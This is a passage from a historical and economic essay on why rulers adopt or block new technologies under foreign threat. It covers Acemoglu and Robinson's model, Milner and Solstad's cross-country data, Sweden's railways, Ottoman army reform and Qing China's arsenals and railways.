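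Once φδ reaches α, a graver threat no longer strengthens the case for adoption, because it lowers both chances of escape in the same proportion. At φδ = 10, the ruler escapes with probability 0.10 if he refuses and 0.11 if he adopts, so the case for adoption is exactly as strong as it was at φδ = 1.25. The 2002 paper argues in a footnote that a stronger threat keeps making adoption more attractive, but its algebra leaves out one factor of α. The 2006 article drops the footnote and claims only that a larger threat "typically" makes blocking less likely. The ruler's choice depends on how much danger adoption would remove, which may be small even when the danger is great.

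The size of α therefore matters. If the technology raised output by 20 percent instead of 10, the ruler with γ = 3 would still block it in peacetime, since 0.84 is less than 0.90, but he would adopt it under a threat of 1.25. The model also uses the same α for output and for strength in war, although a better rifle may strengthen an army far more than it raises output. If a technology raised output by 10 percent but military strength by 30 percent or more, even the ruler with γ = 3 would adopt it under a severe enough threat.

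In the model, output and military strength rise together, so the ruler cannot take one without the other. Actual rulers do seem to have distinguished between them. Acemoglu and Robinson cite the historian Clive Trebilcock, who found that the Prussian state was at first drawn only to industries of military use and was suspicious of railways. This suggests that threatened rulers would buy weapons first and hold out longer against technologies that change society more than they strengthen the army.

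Defeat can also affect the ruler's choice by weakening him at home. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that the Crimean War increased the political threat to the Russian monarchy and so reduced μ. Such a fall could push a ruler towards reform or away from it, depending on how secure he was before. In the table, a ruler whose μ falls from 0.2 to 0.1 starts to adopt even if no foreign army threatens him, but one whose μ falls from 0.5 to 0.3 starts to block because he now has reason to fear change.

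In the Habsburg Empire, a domestic shock had this kind of effect. Emperor Francis I refused a steam railway because he feared it would bring revolution into the country, and the government continued his general policy after he died in 1835. When revolution came anyway in 1848, the regime responded by freeing the peasants, and it promoted industry vigorously in the 1850s. So a policy reversal after a shock is not enough to show that foreign armies caused the reversal.

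### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that adoption costs nothing and takes effect at once, that the threat lasts for one period and never returns, and that the ruler hears of it in time and judges it correctly. Two of the three delays, the decision delay and the building time, are therefore zero. The third, the waiting time, depends on when the threat arrives, which the model does not explain. The model therefore predicts whether a ruler will adopt but not how long he will take.

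Relaxing these assumptions could change the decision as well as its timing. Adoption is less attractive if the ruler needs ten years to build railways, because they can't protect him from an army that may come next year, yet he faces the political risk as soon as construction begins. It is more attractive if the threat persists for decades, since the railways will be ready for later wars. Another assumption in the model is that a defeated ruler loses his throne. If the foreign power wants only a province or a trade treaty, he has less reason to risk a revolt.

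Misjudgement of the threat is harder to fit into the model. In the example with γ = 2, the ruler adopts as soon as φδ exceeds about 1.04, which means a 4 percent chance of invasion if he refuses. He would go on blocking only if he were almost completely unaware of the danger. The model seems to make adoption too easy, mainly because it treats adoption as free. If adoption required him to raise taxes or dismiss loyal troops, he could reasonably wait for much stronger evidence, perhaps including a lost war.

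Acemoglu and Robinson call their readings of history "necessarily speculative" and say that firmer conclusions need statistical tests. Their main cases are the policy changes in Russia after the Crimean War and in Japan after 1853. Both fit the model, but they were among the cases that led Acemoglu and Robinson to add a foreign threat to it.

### A test over two centuries

In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad argue for and test the broader claim that competition between states explains why many countries take up many technologies quickly in some periods and slowly in others. In their formal model, a government receives support both from firms that would lose from a new technology and from consumers who would gain. All three want the country to withstand foreign challenges. When such challenges become more likely, the government has more reason to promote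 the technology and the firms have less reason to fight it. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, by contrast, the foreign threat affects only the ruler's calculation.

The data cover twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries over two centuries. Milner and Solstad added about 16,000 observations to an existing dataset and calculated roughly 90,000 yearly changes in each technology's use per person. They stop counting a technology once its use begins to fall in the leading country. Otherwise, a country that sent fewer telegrams because people had telephones would appear technologically backward.

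They measure competition by how evenly power is spread among states. Each state's power is its average share of the world's population, urban population, military spending, soldiers, iron and steel output, and energy use. An index of concentration combines the shares. If there are n states and πᵢ is the share of state i, the index is

√[(Σπᵢ² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)]

The index is 0 when all states are equal and 1 when one state has everything. For four states with shares of 70, 10, 10 and 10 percent, it is 0.6. The actual index ranged from 0.22 to 0.42. Milner and Solstad treat a low value as a sign of strong competition, and they show separately that wars and military disputes were more common when the index was low.

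In the main regression, the coefficient on concentration is −0.336 (standard error 0.029), so a fall of one standard deviation in the index, from 0.28 to 0.24, goes with a rise in the average growth of technology use from 4.26 to 5.6 percent a year. The regression controls for each country's political regime, its recent wars and the use of the technology in nearby countries. The association holds in separate samples of major powers, minor powers, European countries and non-European countries. Excluding televisions and cash machines, which are little use against an invader, makes the association about 20 percent stronger, as the theory predicts.

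These figures look more precise than they are. Every country has the same value of the index in a given year, so tens of thousands of observations contain fewer than 200 different values of it. Milner and Solstad therefore also average over all countries and technologies, which leaves 188 yearly observations. The coefficient is then −0.352, and concentration alone accounts for about 40 percent of the variation in the worldwide pace of adoption. Controlling for the world's average level of democracy shrinks the coefficient to −0.225, so part of the original association may reflect the spread of democracy.

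Milner and Solstad also check whether changes in concentration came before adoption or after it. They use a Granger test, which checks whether the past values of one series help to predict another series better than that series' own past does. Earlier changes in concentration helped to predict adoption, whether they used one year of past values or up to four, but earlier adoption did not help to predict concentration. This is some evidence against the possibility that new technology was simply redistributing power, at least in the short run. A third factor could still have moved concentration first and adoption later, and Milner and Solstad say that the test cannot establish cause and effect.

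Even if competition did speed up adoption worldwide, this would prove little about any one ruler. The index had the same value for Japan and China in 1870, so it cannot explain why they behaved differently, and Milner and Solstad do not claim that it can. All the variables in the main regression together account for only 9 percent of the variation in yearly changes within countries. The data also measure how much people used a technology, and Milner and Solstad acknowledge that use can grow because machines become easier to buy. When power is dispersed, leading states find it harder to agree to withhold technology, and each has more reason to sell to its enemies' enemies, so imports could rise without any ruler changing his mind.

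One of their measures, changes in military spending by neighbouring states and great powers, is closer to the danger an individual ruler faces. It gives more weight to nearer great powers. Its coefficient has the expected sign but is only 0.001. A one-standard-deviation increase is associated with at most about a third of a percentage point of extra growth a year, against 1.3 points for a comparable fall in concentration. Having been at war in the previous year makes no clear difference either, although this variable does not separate winners from losers.

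### Sweden's railways

Milner and Solstad illustrate the mechanism with Sweden. By 1853 its parliament had debated and rejected state funding for railways for more than 25 years. In the 1840s Count Adolph Eugene von Rosen twice obtained royal permission to build them with private money and failed both times. Opponents recalled the losses on earlier canals and warned that trains would spread cholera. Large landowners feared the political effects of industry.

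The Crimean War broke out in October 1853, the month before parliament met. Sweden did not take part, but a war among the great powers made its politicians anxious, and parliament soon agreed to large public investments. Johan August Gripenstedt, who later oversaw the financing as minister of finance, compared railways to fortifications. The government gave a navy colonel, Nils Ericson, sweeping powers to plan the main lines with defence in mind. The first of these lines opened in the second half of the 1850s, and by the early 1870s the state was spending almost 15 percent of its revenue on railways.

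The military value of railways was already known in 1853. Reports on it had circulated in neighbouring Denmark for two decades, and nobody in the Swedish debates disputed it. The war made defence seem more urgent, much as a rise in φδ does in Acemoglu and Robinson's model. The case therefore supports the claim that a threat can overcome domestic resistance quickly and without a defeat.

Sweden's reversal is weaker evidence for the theory about the international system. Concentration fell by only a third of a standard deviation between 1845 and 1853, which by Milner and Solstad's estimate would add less than half a percentage point to yearly growth in technology use. That is far too little to explain such a reversal. A nearby war is a more plausible explanation. Sweden also had a parliament that could debate and fund the project, so its speed may be a poor guide to what an autocrat would do.

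### Foreign pressure and domestic politics

Both studies share the neorealist idea that states have to keep up with their rivals. Kenneth Waltz, the leading neorealist, wrote in 1979 of an "evolutionary pressure" on states to become more productive and better armed. Rulers might respond by imitating stronger states, which is defensive modernization, or they might fail to see the danger and lose their states to conquest.

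Mark Zachary Taylor, who studies why some countries are more inventive than others, argues more specifically that governments change their policies in favour of new technology when threats from abroad outweigh the dangers of upsetting people at home. He calls this situation "creative insecurity". The idea is close to Acemoglu and Robinson's, but their condition also depends on how much the technology would help against the foreign threat. A ruler may fear an invader far more than he fears his subjects and still refuse a technology that would barely improve his chances against the invader.

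The main objection to all these theories is that domestic politics decides whether a country adopts a technology. According to Milner and Solstad, the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimate that lobbies account for half of the observed variation in the spread of technology. The historian Joel Mokyr explains that lobbying is so common because people whose skills or property depend on an old technique cannot defeat a better one in the market, so they turn to the government. On this view, rulers block technologies because powerful groups would lose money. Acemoglu and Robinson disagree, arguing that a group that kept its political power could use it to claim a share of the gains. They point out that British landowners did not resist industrialization, although it reduced the value of their land, because they expected to stay in control.

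Domestic resistance and foreign threats can both help explain a ruler's choice. In Acemoglu and Robinson's condition, the decision depends on both domestic politics (μ and γ) and the foreign threat (φδ). Domestic politics better explains why two states under similar pressure act differently, while a foreign threat better explains why a state that has resisted for decades changes course in a particular year. Mokyr himself argues that rivalry between European states helped break the hold of vested interests.

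The political scientist Allan Dafoe has proposed a theory, military–economic adaptationism, in which economic and military competition confines societies to a narrow range of technological paths. He accepts that people shape the technologies they use, but thinks this is easier to see when studying a single case, while the effects of competition are clearer across many societies and long periods. The rulers of one state might therefore refuse railways for a generation even if states without them became rare over a century.

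Looking at what each ruler knew and feared when he made the decision guards against treating such a refusal as a mere delay, which is easy to do when we know how things turned out. Walton (2019) warns in *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war* that military historians can slip into this sort of determinism without noticing.

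## Ottoman army reform, 1774 to 1839

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a ruler who chooses to adopt a technology gets it immediately. The Ottoman sultans wanted to adopt the practice of having trained officers drill infantry to move and fire together, but their existing infantry, the janissaries, could depose them for trying. Selim III began building a European-style army in 1792 and lost his throne over it in 1807. In 1826, his cousin Mahmud II destroyed the janissaries, 52 years after Russia defeated the empire in 1774.

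### What the janissaries stood to lose

Kadercan (2014), in *Strong Armies, Slow Adaptation*, traces the janissaries' power to the way earlier sultans had built the corps. Officials took boys from Christian families, converted them to Islam and trained them for years. The men lived in barracks, could not marry until they retired, and served under officers promoted from their own ranks, all of which made them loyal to one another. Most of them were in the capital, and because the throne did not pass automatically to the eldest son, a prince who wanted it needed their support. Between 1617 and 1730, seven of ten reigns ended in dethronement.

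By the eighteenth century the corps had relaxed most of these rules, and membership had become a kind of property. Janissaries married and enrolled their sons. Chiang's student essay *Muskets Made the Ottoman State?* describes them running inns, public baths, market stalls and coffeehouses, while their officers sold certificates of entry to the corps. People traded janissaries' pay tickets like bonds. In the second half of the century the corps had about 400,000 members on paper, but only 20,000 to 50,000 of them fought.

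An honest muster would have cancelled most of those tickets, and daily drill would have kept the shopkeepers among the janissaries away from their shops. A rival army threatened the janissaries more, because a sultan with other troops in the capital would no longer have had to bargain with them. They had already defeated smaller reforms. The grand vizier Köprülü Hüseyin Pasha cut the corps from 70,000 men to 34,000 after the defeats of 1683 to 1699, but he lost his post in 1702, and within months the corps was back above 53,000. A generation later the Comte de Bonneval, a French officer, taught European drill to the 300 men of the bombardier corps. Sultan Mahmud I wanted to expand that corps to 10,000 but gave up when the janissaries objected.

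### Selim III's New Order

At Kagul in 1770, a sick and exhausted Russian army took about four hours to rout an Ottoman army perhaps five times its size. The peace of 1774 brought Russia to the Black Sea and put it in a position to take the Crimea. The first Ottoman response was a small one, a rapid-fire artillery unit that Baron de Tott, a French officer, trained at a site outside Istanbul. It was safer to start with artillery than with muskets because the gunners did not compete with the janissaries.

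A second war with Russia, which Austria joined, was going badly when Selim III came to the throne in 1789. According to *The Origins of Ottoman Military Reform* (Shaw, 1965), Selim tried during the war to persuade the janissaries to accept European weapons and tactics, but they refused. Meanwhile his grand vizier, Koca Yusuf Pasha, had gathered a group of captured renegades who drilled with Russian weapons in front of his tent as entertainment. After the peace of 1792 Selim went to watch them, and their massed fire impressed him so much that he made them the core of a new army.

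Selim's ministers mostly accepted the plan but disagreed about how to disguise the army and pay for it. Yusuf Pasha wanted to attach it to the existing corps, because an openly separate force might provoke a revolt before it could defend itself. Tatarcık Abdullah, a senior cleric, answered that every source of revenue already had an assigned purpose and that the old corps would protest if any of their revenue went to new troops. As a compromise, the army, called the New Order (Nizam-i Cedid), got its own treasury, but its soldiers officially belonged to the palace gardeners, an old corps of guards. They trained ten miles north of the city, and Selim did not publish their regulations until September 1794.

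The new treasury took over valuable tax farms as they fell vacant and seized the estates of cavalrymen who neglected their duties. Shaw's companion article, *The Nizam-I Cedid Army under Sultan Selim III 1789-1807* (1965), lists the treasury's other taxes, on wine, spirits, tobacco, coffee, cotton, wool and sheep. The treasury's income rose from about 3 million piasters in 1795 to 6.5 million in 1798. The new treasury also had to compensate the old one and pay for the artillery's new equipment, barracks and salaries. Selim kept the army small at first and expanded it as the money came in.

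| Date | Enlisted men in the New Order army |
|---|---|
| September 1794 | 468 |
| May 1797 | 2,536 |
| September 1799 | 4,317 |
| April 1800 | 6,029 |
| July 1801 | 9,263 |
| End of 1806 | 22,685 |

The army grew faster than its officers could train it. By 1800, nine in ten men came from the villages and tribes of Anatolia. Many deserted with their new weapons and turned to banditry, and others robbed villages along the Bosporus. The drill grounds were also too small. Under rules revised in 1801, each company at the original camp used them every fourth day, and the men could take outside jobs in their free time, as the janissaries had long done.

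New Order troops did well in the few campaigns they joined. About 700 helped resist Napoleon's advance in 1799, and 2,000 later fought beside the British in Egypt. But the janissaries objected to serving with them, so Selim kept most of the new troops out of the main army. That army kept losing, and Selim got little military benefit from a politically risky reform.

### The revolt of 1807

In 1805 Selim tried to extend the New Order to the Balkans. Local notables captured Edirne, the intended base, and threatened to march on Istanbul. Selim withdrew his troops and made the head of the janissaries grand vizier. In May 1807 the janissary auxiliaries who manned the Bosporus forts rebelled against an attempt to reform them too. Selim dissolved the New Order, hoping to save himself, but the rebels deposed him, put his cousin Mustafa IV on the throne and killed all the New Order soldiers they could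 find. The janissaries also obtained an opinion from the religious authorities that the reforms violated religious law.

Shaw blames Selim's character, because he thinks the trained troops could easily have dispersed the rebels of 1805 and that Selim sacrificed his own supporters in every crisis. This is hard to test, because the new army never fought the janissaries in the capital. Shaw also describes widespread public hostility to the reforms. Rising taxes, food shortages and the soldiers' robberies must have made it worse. Yildiz, in *Ottoman Military Organization 1800-1918*, calls the revolt of 1807 a popular uprising led by janissaries. If Selim had ordered his troops to fire, he might have had to fight much of the city.

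The janissaries rebelled in the middle of a war with Russia, which is hard to reconcile with Milner and Solstad's claim that foreign danger weakens domestic resistance. Perhaps, unlike the sultan, they did not believe that the New Order would help win the war, or perhaps they cared more about losing their pay than about losing a province.

### How Mahmud II prepared

In 1808 Alemdar Mustafa Pasha, a governor from what is now Bulgaria, marched on Istanbul to restore Selim. Mustafa IV had Selim killed first, so Alemdar put Mahmud II on the throne, became grand vizier and began another new army with his own mercenaries. The janissaries rose again that November, and Alemdar died in the fighting. Mahmud survived partly because he had Mustafa IV killed, which left the rebels no other prince of the dynasty to enthrone.

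For the next eighteen years Mahmud tried to win over the people who had failed to defend Selim. He put reformers into key posts and raised loyal, European-trained units inside the existing army, where they alarmed the janissaries less. He won over the leading clergy, so in 1826 the religious authorities backed him instead of the rebels. The name of his planned army, the Trained Victorious Soldiers of Muhammad, was also meant to forestall religious objections. He also won support among Istanbul's residents.

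The gunners had their own reasons to support him. They belonged to the most modernized part of the army, Selim's treasury had paid for their equipment and barracks, and in Kadercan's account they neither competed with the janissaries nor depended on them. The janissaries had tolerated the artillery reforms for half a century, and those reforms had created a force that could destroy them.

A revolt inside the empire pushed Mahmud to act. Greek rebels had been fighting his troops since 1821, and the Ottoman army's incompetence alarmed him. The janissaries rose for the last time on 15 June 1826, and Mahmud ordered the artillery to destroy their barracks. *Chasing Janissary Ghosts*, a study of his later fear of another uprising, puts the janissaries' final stand at no more than an hour. Their quick collapse surprised Mahmud and his advisers, who had worried for years about the corps's numbers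 and popular support. He abolished the corps two days later.

Kadercan attributes the janissaries' collapse in 1826 to a loss of unity, because they had split into factions by the nineteenth century, but Mahmud's allies explain it more directly. The clergy and much of the city supported the janissaries when they overthrew Selim in 1807, but opposed them in 1826, when they also faced artillery. Lost unity is a plausible cause, but the corps had been relaxing its recruitment and training for most of the eighteenth century and still overthrew Selim. Its unity would have had to decline sharply in the next nineteen years to explain why it lost in 1826.

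### Muhammad Ali's army and the shortage of officers

The destruction of the janissaries left the empire almost defenceless. They had also policed Istanbul, so Mahmud needed replacements at once. Levy (1971), in *The Officer Corps in Sultan Mahmud II's New Ottoman Army, 1826-39*, contrasts Mahmud's haste with the method of Muhammad Ali, the governor of Egypt and nominally the sultan's vassal. Levy dates the start of Muhammad Ali's officer school to 1816, when the French colonel Sève began training 500 young men at Aswan, far from Cairo. Muhammad Ali recruited his first regiments only three years later, once the school had produced a thousand officers. By 1826 his troops had proved themselves in Arabia, the Sudan and Greece.

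Muhammad Ali had an easier political task than Mahmud. The Mamluks, Egypt's old military caste, were outsiders to the society they ruled, and once he had destroyed them he faced little opposition. The janissaries, by contrast, had married into Ottoman society and worked in its trades, and most of the empire's governors were soldiers of the old order. Mahmud's first commander for the new army was a former janissary.

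Mahmud enrolled soldiers before he had officers to lead them. He turned to veterans of the New Order, but most were too old or had been inactive too long. Shaw writes that these veterans formed the core of the new army, but Levy, who looks more closely at individual appointments, finds that they soon proved unsuitable. In August 1826 Mahmud asked Muhammad Ali for twelve officers. Muhammad Ali, who did not want a stronger sultan, replied that his Egyptians were not ready and that his foreign instructors had grown used to high salaries.

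The remark about salaries was accurate enough. Sève earned 17,500 kuruş a month in Egypt, while Mahmud's chief infantry instructor, a former French sergeant, earned 1,200. France's move towards Britain and Russia in support of the Greeks also limited foreign help. But the Ottoman government refused some of the help it was offered. When a French general volunteered in 1828 to lead the regular army against Russia without pay, the foreign minister offered him a post as an instructor instead. An official directive confined foreign officers to training and reserved command and discipline for Ottomans.

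The results were poor. Junior officers came straight from the ranks without special training, and a traveller who watched a drill in 1827 saw a colonel running around doing the work of sergeants. Russian troops captured Edirne in 1829. Muhammad Ali's army then seized Syria and, for a time, part of Anatolia. In 1839 Mahmud's government sent an army to threaten Syria but ordered its commander not to fight on open ground, because it knew the troops manoeuvred badly. Muhammad Ali's son Ibrahim forced a battle at Nizib on 24 June. The Ottoman troops took so long to form up that their officers kept them in position for three days and nights. The troops were exhausted before the fighting began, and a concentrated bombardment broke them.

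Mahmud died a few days after Nizib. In November his son Abdülmecid issued a decree that promised subjects security of life and property, regular taxes and orderly conscription with limited terms of service. The Tanzimat reforms that followed went well beyond the army. European powers, rather than the new regiments, forced Muhammad Ali to give up Syria, and they limited his army to 18,000 men. Thirteen years after Mahmud destroyed the janissaries, the Ottoman government still depended on foreign rivals to protect it from one of its own governors.

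### Culture, technology and the interests of soldiers

In *Guns for the Sultan*, as summarized in a review by Ayduz, Gábor Ágoston finds from archival records that the Ottomans matched their European opponents in making cannon and produced enough gunpowder for themselves until the middle of the eighteenth century. This is strong evidence against an older explanation for the slow pace of reform, which holds that Islam, or a belief in their own superiority, kept the Ottomans from seeing European advances. Ágoston attributes Europe's later victories to better drill, command and administration, and only to a limited extent to better guns.

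The janissaries controlled drill and command, which fits Kadercan's argument that an army can block reform if its members see themselves as one body and the ruler's survival depends on them. European kings before the French Revolution mostly had armies that met neither condition. Many of their soldiers were hired foreigners (70 percent of the French army in 1558 was German or Swiss), and around 1,500 regiment owners competed for business during the Thirty Years' War. A king who wanted a new drill could hire someone who taught it. Russia is a closer parallel to the Ottoman case. Its musketeer guards, the streltsy, obstructed Peter the Great's army reforms until he destroyed them after a mutiny in 1698.

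The janissaries refused systematic drill, the pike and the bayonet, which would have changed how they trained and fought, but the sultans could import weapons and reform the navy with much less trouble. This pattern is Kadercan's best evidence that the janissaries' resistance did not come from a general dislike of foreign ideas. The clergy were not uniformly hostile either, since the chief jurist was among the leading supporters of Selim's new army in 1792.

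However, Chiang cites research showing that janissaries practised volley fire, in which ranks take turns to shoot and reload, at the siege of Esztergom in 1605. Volley fire takes training, so the corps cannot have rejected every form of drill then. Its resistance may have hardened later, as its members acquired shops and families.

Culture is harder to dismiss as an explanation after 1826. The janissaries were gone, yet the government still would not let Christians command its troops. Anscombe (2010) argues in *Islam and the Age of Ottoman Reform* that a Muslim backlash in the 1830s stalled the reforms and almost cost the dynasty its throne, and that later reformers had to avoid seeming to betray Islamic principles. Muslims supplied all of the empire's soldiers and much of its revenue, so their beliefs mattered to the sultan for practical reasons too. Kadercan's argument therefore explains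 the old army's long survival better than the new army's weakness.

### Four dates for measuring the delays

The delay before reform can be measured from 1697, when a Habsburg army routed an Ottoman force twice its size at Zenta. The Ottomans had already faced drilled European infantry in the war of 1593 to 1606, but back then they could still compensate with larger numbers. At Zenta they lost more than 30,000 men, and the Habsburgs lost about 2,100.

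The best date for the shock is 1774. The losses confirmed by the peace of 1699 led to Hüseyin Pasha's cuts, but his opponents soon undid them, and Bonneval's work stayed small. Reform efforts became more persistent after 1774 and led to the New Order. Dating the shock to 1699 would shorten the waiting time from 77 years to 2 and lengthen the decision delay from 52 years to 127.

Mahmud II made the lasting decision to reform the army in 1826. Selim III had made the same decision in 1792, only 18 years after the defeat of 1774, but the revolt of 1807 reversed it.

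The date when the building time ended is the least certain of the four. New regiments existed within weeks of the janissaries' destruction, but at Nizib they still could not manoeuvre in battle. Zürcher's *The Ottoman Conscription System in Theory and Practice, 1844–1918* begins its account of conscription in 1844, which is a reasonable end date because the army then had a regular supply of recruits. That gives a building time of 18 years, though conscription is better evidence of the new army's size than of its skill.

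## Qing China: arsenals after 1860, railways after 1895

Like the janissaries, who tolerated new cannon but refused new drill, China's Qing court adopted foreign technology selectively. British and French troops entered Beijing in October 1860, and within about a year a Chinese governor had founded a factory for Western-style weapons. But the court did not approve a railway programme until 1889, and the country had very little track when Japan defeated it in 1895.

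### Why 1860 changed more than 1842

After losing the First Opium War, China ceded Hong Kong, paid an indemnity and opened five ports to foreign trade. The war did not threaten the dynasty, because Britain wanted trade and compensation rather than the throne. Bo, Liu and Zhou (2022) point out in *Military Investment and the Rise of Industrial Clusters* that most regions still had virtually no contact with the West afterward. In *Naval Warfare and the Refraction of China's Self-Strengthening Reforms*, Elman (2004) describes the navy of 1839 as mainly a coastal force against pirates and dates its revival to after 1865. A ruler has little reason to take political risks at home after losing a war over trade that did not threaten his throne.

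The Second Opium War reached the capital, and the emperor fled. By then the Taiping rebels, who wanted to overthrow the dynasty, had held much of the lower Yangtze valley for several years. In July 1861 Prince Gong, the emperor's half-brother, and two other senior officials urged the throne to master Western technology. They wanted steamships and guns to fight the rebels and strengthen the army.

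The Taiping rebellion and the foreign occupation came together, so it is hard to say how much the occupation alone would have changed. According to Haym and Motin, the government worried more about internal stability than about Western pressure, and its officials began to lose interest in deeper military reform after they beat the Taiping in 1864. Many conservatives in the 1860s also believed that China could defeat the Europeans if it really wanted to, and that it had lost only because Beijing had held back.

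Weapons were an easy choice in any case, because the court did not have to trade safety from its subjects for safety from foreigners. Guns helped against foreigners and probably also made the court harder to overthrow, at least while the men who held them stayed loyal.

### The arsenals and the governors who ran them

Historians call the subsequent programme the Self-Strengthening Movement. Bo and colleagues count 30 munitions factories and four shipyards founded between 1861 and 1894. The central government had no overall plan for them and usually did not fund them. Before the Taiping war, land taxes had supplied about 70 percent of its revenue. The fighting ruined farming in more than half of the provinces, so the court let governors raise new taxes, such as the likin on goods in transit, and spend what remained after a fixed payment to Beijing. Governors who believed in Western technology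 spent some of this money on arsenals.

Some provincial officials moved their arsenals or founded new ones when they changed posts. Zhang Zhidong started a factory in Guangdong, in the far south, that would take three years to fund. The court transferred him to Hubei before he had all the money, and his successor asked Beijing to send the machines somewhere else. Zhang offered to take them, saying that Hubei had plenty of coal and better waterways, and Beijing agreed. Ding Baozhen founded one arsenal in Shandong, on the coast, and another in Sichuan, deep inland, when he became governor there.

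Bo and colleagues put the total investment at 55 million taels or more (a tael was about 37 grams of silver), roughly 3.5 percent of government spending in the period. In their introduction they call the 3.5 percent a share of national income, but this must be a mistake, since it would put China's national income at only about 46 million taels a year, not much more than the roughly 30 million that Haym and Motin give for the state's annual revenue.

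The largest of the factories was the Jiangnan Arsenal in Shanghai. Li Hongzhang, then governor of Jiangsu, created it in 1865 from an American firm's machine shop and paid for its production facilities mainly out of Shanghai's customs duties. By mid-1867 it was making 15 muskets and 100 shrapnel shells a day and 18 howitzers a month, and the army used the howitzers against the Nian, another group of rebels. It built eleven ships between 1868 and 1876, all but one of them warships. Elman reports that its copies of the American Remington rifle were inferior to imported ones and cost more. The arsenal's translators had published 98 foreign works by 1879. A book on Krupp guns sold 904 copies in eight years.

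Zuo Zongtang, another governor-general, founded the Fuzhou Navy Yard in 1866 with French engineers under Prosper Giquel. It launched fifteen ships between June 1869 and February 1874. Costs far exceeded the estimates, partly because the yard paid its foreign staff a total of 12,000 taels a month, compared with 10,000 for 2,000 Chinese workmen. After 1880 the provincial customs office stopped paying the full 600,000 taels it owed the yard each year, and by 1895 it was sending less than 200,000. The yard completed only nineteen ships between 1874 and 1897.

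Li Hongzhang built up the northern fleet after he became governor-general of Zhili, the province around Beijing. Chinese yards could not produce enough ships, so he bought his most powerful ones in Europe. The fleet had bases at Port Arthur and Weihaiwei from the early 1880s. Li did not command the other regional squadrons, and when a French flotilla attacked at Fuzhou in 1884, the ships there fought without help from the rest of the navy. The French badly damaged the Fuzhou shipyard. Ten years later, the northern fleet fought Japan largely alone.

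The court handed many decisions about money and arms to the governors because it needed the taxes and troops they could raise against the Taiping. The arsenals came afterward, so they did not cause this transfer of power.

### The Woosung railway

The British trading firm Jardine, Matheson & Co. built China's first working railway without the government's permission. The light line ran nine miles from Shanghai to Woosung (now Wusong), near the mouth of the Yangtze, and opened in mid-1876. British diplomats raised the matter with the Chinese authorities, who agreed that autumn to buy the line. Trains ran until October 1877, when Shen Baozhen, the governor-general in Nanjing, closed the railway. He had it dismantled and shipped to Taiwan, where the rails were left to rust.

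Historians disagree about why. Bodies and Structures 2.0's *China's First Railroads* emphasizes worries about the political and economic effects of railways, and a wish to remedy the lack of informed consent from the throne. *Merchants, Mandarins, and the Railway* (2015) instead cites a lack of money. It describes Shen as a reformer who meant to rebuild the line in Taiwan but never received the funds, because the government was bad at raising money for expensive projects.

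Both explanations can be true. The foreign firm's trespass was a good reason to close the railway in Shanghai, and the lack of money explains why nobody relaid it in Taiwan. Dislike of machines is an unlikely motive for the closure, since Shen had run the Fuzhou yard for years and had opened coal mines in Taiwan, where a railway would have been useful. If funds were the main obstacle, the episode is poor evidence that the court feared railways, though it still shows that the court did not think them worth much money in 1877.

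### The debates of the 1880s

In 1880, when war with Russia seemed possible, the general Liu Mingchuan asked the court to build railways to move troops north quickly. Li Hongzhang supported him, but the court refused in early 1881. Opponents warned that an invader who landed on the coast could use the same railways to reach Beijing.

*Eisenbahn/Kultur* (2004), a volume on railways and culture edited by Günter Dinhobl, lists four more objections. Tracks might disturb feng shui, the spiritual forces people believed ran through the landscape, and with it the peace of many families' ancestral graves. Boatmen, carters and porters might lose their work. Railways would also bring large numbers of Europeans or Westernized Chinese to work permanently across a wide area. Finally, railways would require large foreign loans, which the government had so far avoided.

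Some of these objections were reasonable. Unemployed boatmen and porters were a real danger to a government that had just survived a huge rebellion, and loans could give foreign creditors a hold over it. The fear that railways would help an invader falls outside Acemoglu and Robinson's model, which does not include technologies of that kind. If railways helped the invader as much as the defender, a greater foreign threat would give the court no more reason to build them. In June 1900 about 2,000 foreign troops did try to reach Beijing by train from Tianjin, but they had to turn back because Chinese fighters had torn up the track.

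Li made more progress by starting small. In 1881 his coal company at Kaiping, near Tangshan, laid a few miles of track from its mine to a canal. The line reached Tianjin by 1888 and later continued toward Manchuria. According to a well-known story, Li gave the empress dowager Cixi, who dominated the court, a miniature railway about two kilometres long in the palace grounds. In the story, she had eunuchs pull the carriages because she feared a steam engine would upset the feng shui.

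The court accepted the telegraph with much less trouble. In 1885, after the war with France, the American minister in Beijing forwarded the last memorial of Zuo Zongtang, founder of the Fuzhou yard. In his covering dispatch, *Mr. Denby to Mr. Bayard*, the minister agreed with Zuo that telegraph lines had become "indispensable in China". A telegraph line was cheap, took up little land, put few people out of work and let Beijing send orders to a distant army at once. Prussia's government had likewise favoured military industries while it still distrusted railways.

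Opinion on railways was shifting too, though supporters sometimes celebrated too early. In the 1880s, a Chinese illustrated paper translated by MIT Visualizing Cultures reported that the court had approved a trial line from the coast to Tianjin and told Li to raise money for another from Tianjin to Tongzhou, just outside Beijing. When Li tried to build the Tongzhou line in 1888, his opponents again objected that an invader could use it to reach the capital. Zhang Zhidong proposed a line from Beijing south to Hankou instead, safely inland, and the court approved it in 1889. Haym and Motin treat 1889 as the year Cixi first allowed railways to develop.

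The approval led to little construction. The government soon moved the money to the Manchurian line because it was worried about Russia, which delayed the Hankou line. In 1894 China still had only a few hundred kilometres of railway, including 107 in Taiwan.

### What the defeats of 1895 and 1900 changed

Japan's victory in 1895 was harder to dismiss than the earlier defeats, because Japan had been the weaker neighbour for centuries and had started to modernize its army in earnest only in the 1860s. Elman describes how many Chinese concluded that ships and guns were not enough and that they had to follow Japan in reforming politics and education too.

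Foreign powers imposed some of the changes that followed. The peace treaty allowed foreign firms to open factories in China and required an indemnity so large that the government had to borrow abroad to pay it. This weakened one of the old arguments against railways, since China was going into debt anyway. German troops seized a harbour in Shandong in 1897, and the following year Germany obtained the right to build railways in the province. France gained a line from Vietnam into Yunnan. Russia's line across Manchuria was less clearly imposed, because the court granted it in 1896 in exchange for an alliance against Japan, though the court was not very free to refuse.

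The court chose other changes itself. It revived the line from Beijing to Hankou with a Belgian loan, and trains ran the whole way by 1906. It relaxed its restrictions on private industry and created a ministry of commerce in 1903. It put Yuan Shikai, an official who had served in Korea, in charge of a German-style force near Tianjin, which became the core of the New Army. China had 8,517.5 kilometres of railway in 1912, according to figures cited by Bo and colleagues, after growth of nearly 500 kilometres a year since the war. Japan, a far smaller country, built 7,152 kilometres between 1872 and 1907. A good part of China's track belonged to foreign powers, so the total overstates how much the court had modernized by choice.

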